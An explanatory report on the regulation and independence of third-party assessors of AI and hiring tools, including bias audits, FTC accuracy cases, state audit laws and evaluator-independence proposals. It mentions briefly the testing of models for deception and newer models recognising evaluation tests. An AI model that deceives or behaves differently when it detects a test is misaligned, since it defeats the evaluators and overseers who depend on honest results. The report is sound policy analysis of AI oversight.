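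The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a similar complaint in 2024 against Aon, a large consulting company. Aon sells a personality test, an AI-scored video interview and a set of cognitive games. The ACLU alleged that Aon had deceptively marketed them as free of bias, although some of the personality test's questions resemble those clinicians use to identify autism and mental health conditions. Aon replied that its assessments follow industry best practice and legal and professional guidelines. Both complaints are allegations, not findings, but they concern the vendor's own statements rather than the employer's use of the test.

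*Mobley v. Workday* could change vendors' legal position more. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the screening to it. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40 as well.

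Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if courts treat vendors as agents, a vendor whose product has a disparate impact may have to defend the product's validity instead of leaving that to its customers.

### A bias audit that doesn't ask whether the tool works

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that score or recommend people for jobs and promotions. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

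The audit consists mostly of simple calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selected, then divides it by the highest group's share. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless someone challenges it under discrimination law.

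None of these calculations involves job performance, so a tool that chose candidates at random would probably also produce excellent ratios. The law bars auditors who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the vendor or employer, but it doesn't require auditors to have any qualifications.

A narrow audit can still be useful because it shows applicants selection rates they would otherwise never have seen, and a bad ratio may prompt questions. But the rules apply only to tools that weigh heavily in the decision. An employer that says a recruiter considers the score alongside everything else can often conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders will find that hard to check.

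Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had received two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints is especially unlikely to work here because rejected applicants often don't know that a company used an automated tool.

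A city that required a similar audit of AI models' ethics scores would run into the same problems. Vendors would produce the required number regardless of what it measured, and the public would have to trust the city to notice which vendors hadn't produced one.

### Accuracy claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against a vendor directly. Its long-standing advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and a company that says tests prove something must have those tests. The policy protects business customers as well as consumers. It is the closest American law comes to a general duty on vendors to have validity evidence, but the duty covers only what a vendor chooses to claim.

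In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool was only 53 per cent accurate on general text in independent testing. The underlying model was developed for academic writing, but Workado also advertised the tool for blog posts and other ordinary text. The company may therefore have had a reasonable product for one use and sold it for another, which is the mistake the modern definition of validity is meant to prevent. Under the settlement, Workado must have and keep competent and reliable evidence for any claim it makes about the tool's effectiveness.

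In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the software was free of gender and racial bias. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, though it claimed to have used millions of faces. A month earlier, the FTC had accused Evolv of overstating how well its AI-powered scanners detect weapons in schools. Evolv's settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

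Anyone with enough examples can check a claimed success rate for detecting weapons or AI-written text, because those tasks have right answers. A claim about values is harder to disprove. The FTC could reasonably demand supporting studies from a vendor whose advertising claims models with higher integrity scores cause fewer incidents, but a vendor that advertises only "trust" or calls an agent a "Smart Contract Butler" may not have made a factual claim to test. Strict policing of accuracy claims could therefore push some vendors towards vaguer advertising, which has the same appeal as a vague personality sketch.

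The FTC also acts after the product is on sale, and can pursue only a few of the companies it hears about. But its cases show that an unsupported written claim exposes a vendor to legal risk, so a buyer can usefully ask the vendor to put a specific claim in writing.

### What the new rules ask of AI assessors

In 2025 and 2026, governments and AI companies turned their attention to the assessors of AI systems. Most of their measures concern the safety of the most advanced models rather than the values of AI models in general, but the same vendors may sell both kinds of assessment.

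*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, a survey published in September by the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, covers proposals from states, Congress, the White House and industry. It says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are "notoriously difficult" to construct. Even an honest, skilled and well-funded assessor can therefore lack a valid test.

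At the same time, the group published a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, with eight conditions for effective assessment. In it, the group warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people, and cites New York City's law as one that was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The main measures differ in who has to act and in what they ask of the assessor.

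| Measure | Who has to act | What it asks of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Independence from the developer |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Registration with the state |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Nothing yet, but working groups will set standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Nothing yet, but the commission will study licensing |
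| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | To be external to the company |
| UK assurance roadmap | Government and industry | Voluntary professional standards, once they exist |

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from January 2028 the law will require developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. These developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A framework might promise to test every new model for deception. An auditor could then confirm that the developer ran the test and recorded the result, even if the test doesn't predict deception in use. The clean audit would be accurate, but readers could easily take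 it as evidence about the model.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which put their reputation at stake when they approve a company's books, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Reputation is a weaker check on ethics assessors because their mistakes are harder to see. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, and false accounts tend to come to light when the company runs out of money. There are no comparable rules for what counts as integrity in a model, and an ethics score that predicts nothing may never produce a scandal that anyone traces back to it.

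California's AB 1405 is unusual because it puts a duty on the assessor. It sets up a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Depending on how the state interprets "audit", this could cover some vendors of values assessments. Buyers can use a registry to identify a vendor, and it could make it easier to complain about one, but registration alone is not evidence of competence. The working groups under SB 813 will make the more important decisions, because they can decide whether assessors have to show that their methods work. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

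Other drafts focus on independence. A bill introduced in July in the New York State Assembly (2026) excludes affiliates of large developers from its definition of a third-party verifier. That would stop a developer from using its own subsidiary, but the definition alone would not exclude a consulting firm that gets most of its income from the developer.

### The dispute over who qualifies

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of it as "police yourselves". According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.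 They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies' minimum internal standards for their safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work before there are any standards to audit against. This might help if the companies let auditors criticise the drafts, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent checks on assessors' work and reports that state what the assessor left out.

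Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would probably benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. Publishers of integrity tests faced the same pressure, because a careful validation study costs far more than a testimonial. But established firms already have qualifications, and almost no one yet has evidence that an assessment predicts conduct, so buyers should notice if an industry asks for rules on qualifications but not on that evidence.

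Desai also accepts that technical evaluators and traditional auditors have different skills, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She cites a joint service from the accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines an ordinary audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing is much better than a permanent certificate, but a model that changes a week after one test could be in use for nearly three months before the next.

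Researchers who evaluate models have proposed their own conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and publish their methods and the terms of their access. It also says that companies should use several evaluators with deep technical expertise and let them report where they disagree.

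The letter's request for several evaluators bears most directly on validity. If two teams use different methods and reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is convergent evidence. If they disagree, readers at least learn that the result depends on the method. The letter's other conditions make an evaluator more likely to report what it finds, but they don't ensure that its test can detect anything.

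These conditions would exclude some assessors that developers already use. The day after the letter appeared, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* that Anthropic had chosen Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture, a large consulting company, had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude, which could well count as other significant business. Accenture may still do careful work, and it has a reputation to protect with other clients, but a buyer should know about the partnership when reading its reports. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions more generally whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will provide meaningful oversight.

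Even a fully independent assessor usually works for a client that chose it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors the developers selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Ownership rules leave assessors with an incentive to please the developer, and this proposal would remove much of it. The clearinghouse would still have to decide which methods to accredit, and a poor choice would affect every assessment.

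### Licensing people or testing methods

The British government has treated assessors as a profession that needs to grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimates that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. The department planned a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap dates from the previous government, so the current one may not carry out all of it.

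The code concerns assessors' conduct, and the framework concerns their competence. The fund could pay for research on whether assessment methods work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examines the same idea of making AI assurance a profession, with training, certification and codes of conduct like those in medicine and law. Doctors' licences are valuable partly because medical schools teach treatments that researchers have tested. Assessors of AI values have few tested methods to learn, so a certificate might mainly show that its holder knows the current methods.

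Those methods may also go out of date quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A licensing exam based on this year's tests could therefore favour assessors skilled at running tests that newer models recognise.

This is a reason to be cautious about licences. Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's federal bill in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Open entry lets small research groups develop new tests without first satisfying a licensing board. It also leaves room for evaluators such as METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports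 but is not an accredited audit firm. However, a company with no relevant skills could also call itself an evaluator, and a buyer might not know the difference.

A regulator could avoid much of this trade-off by setting requirements for the evidence instead of the person. Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, the assumptions behind them and the version of the system they examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a framework from the organisation AVERI, argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety and security. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. The framework sets out four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

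MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. A similar arrangement would let a vendor test a model on the developer's systems while keeping its test items secret. Wider use would remove one of the more credible excuses for not testing models on unseen questions.

Some states licensed polygraph examiners, which allowed the states to ensure that examiners had trained, passed an exam and followed the procedure. Licensed examiners may well have run fairer sessions than unlicensed ones, but an applicant who failed because of nerves still lost the job.
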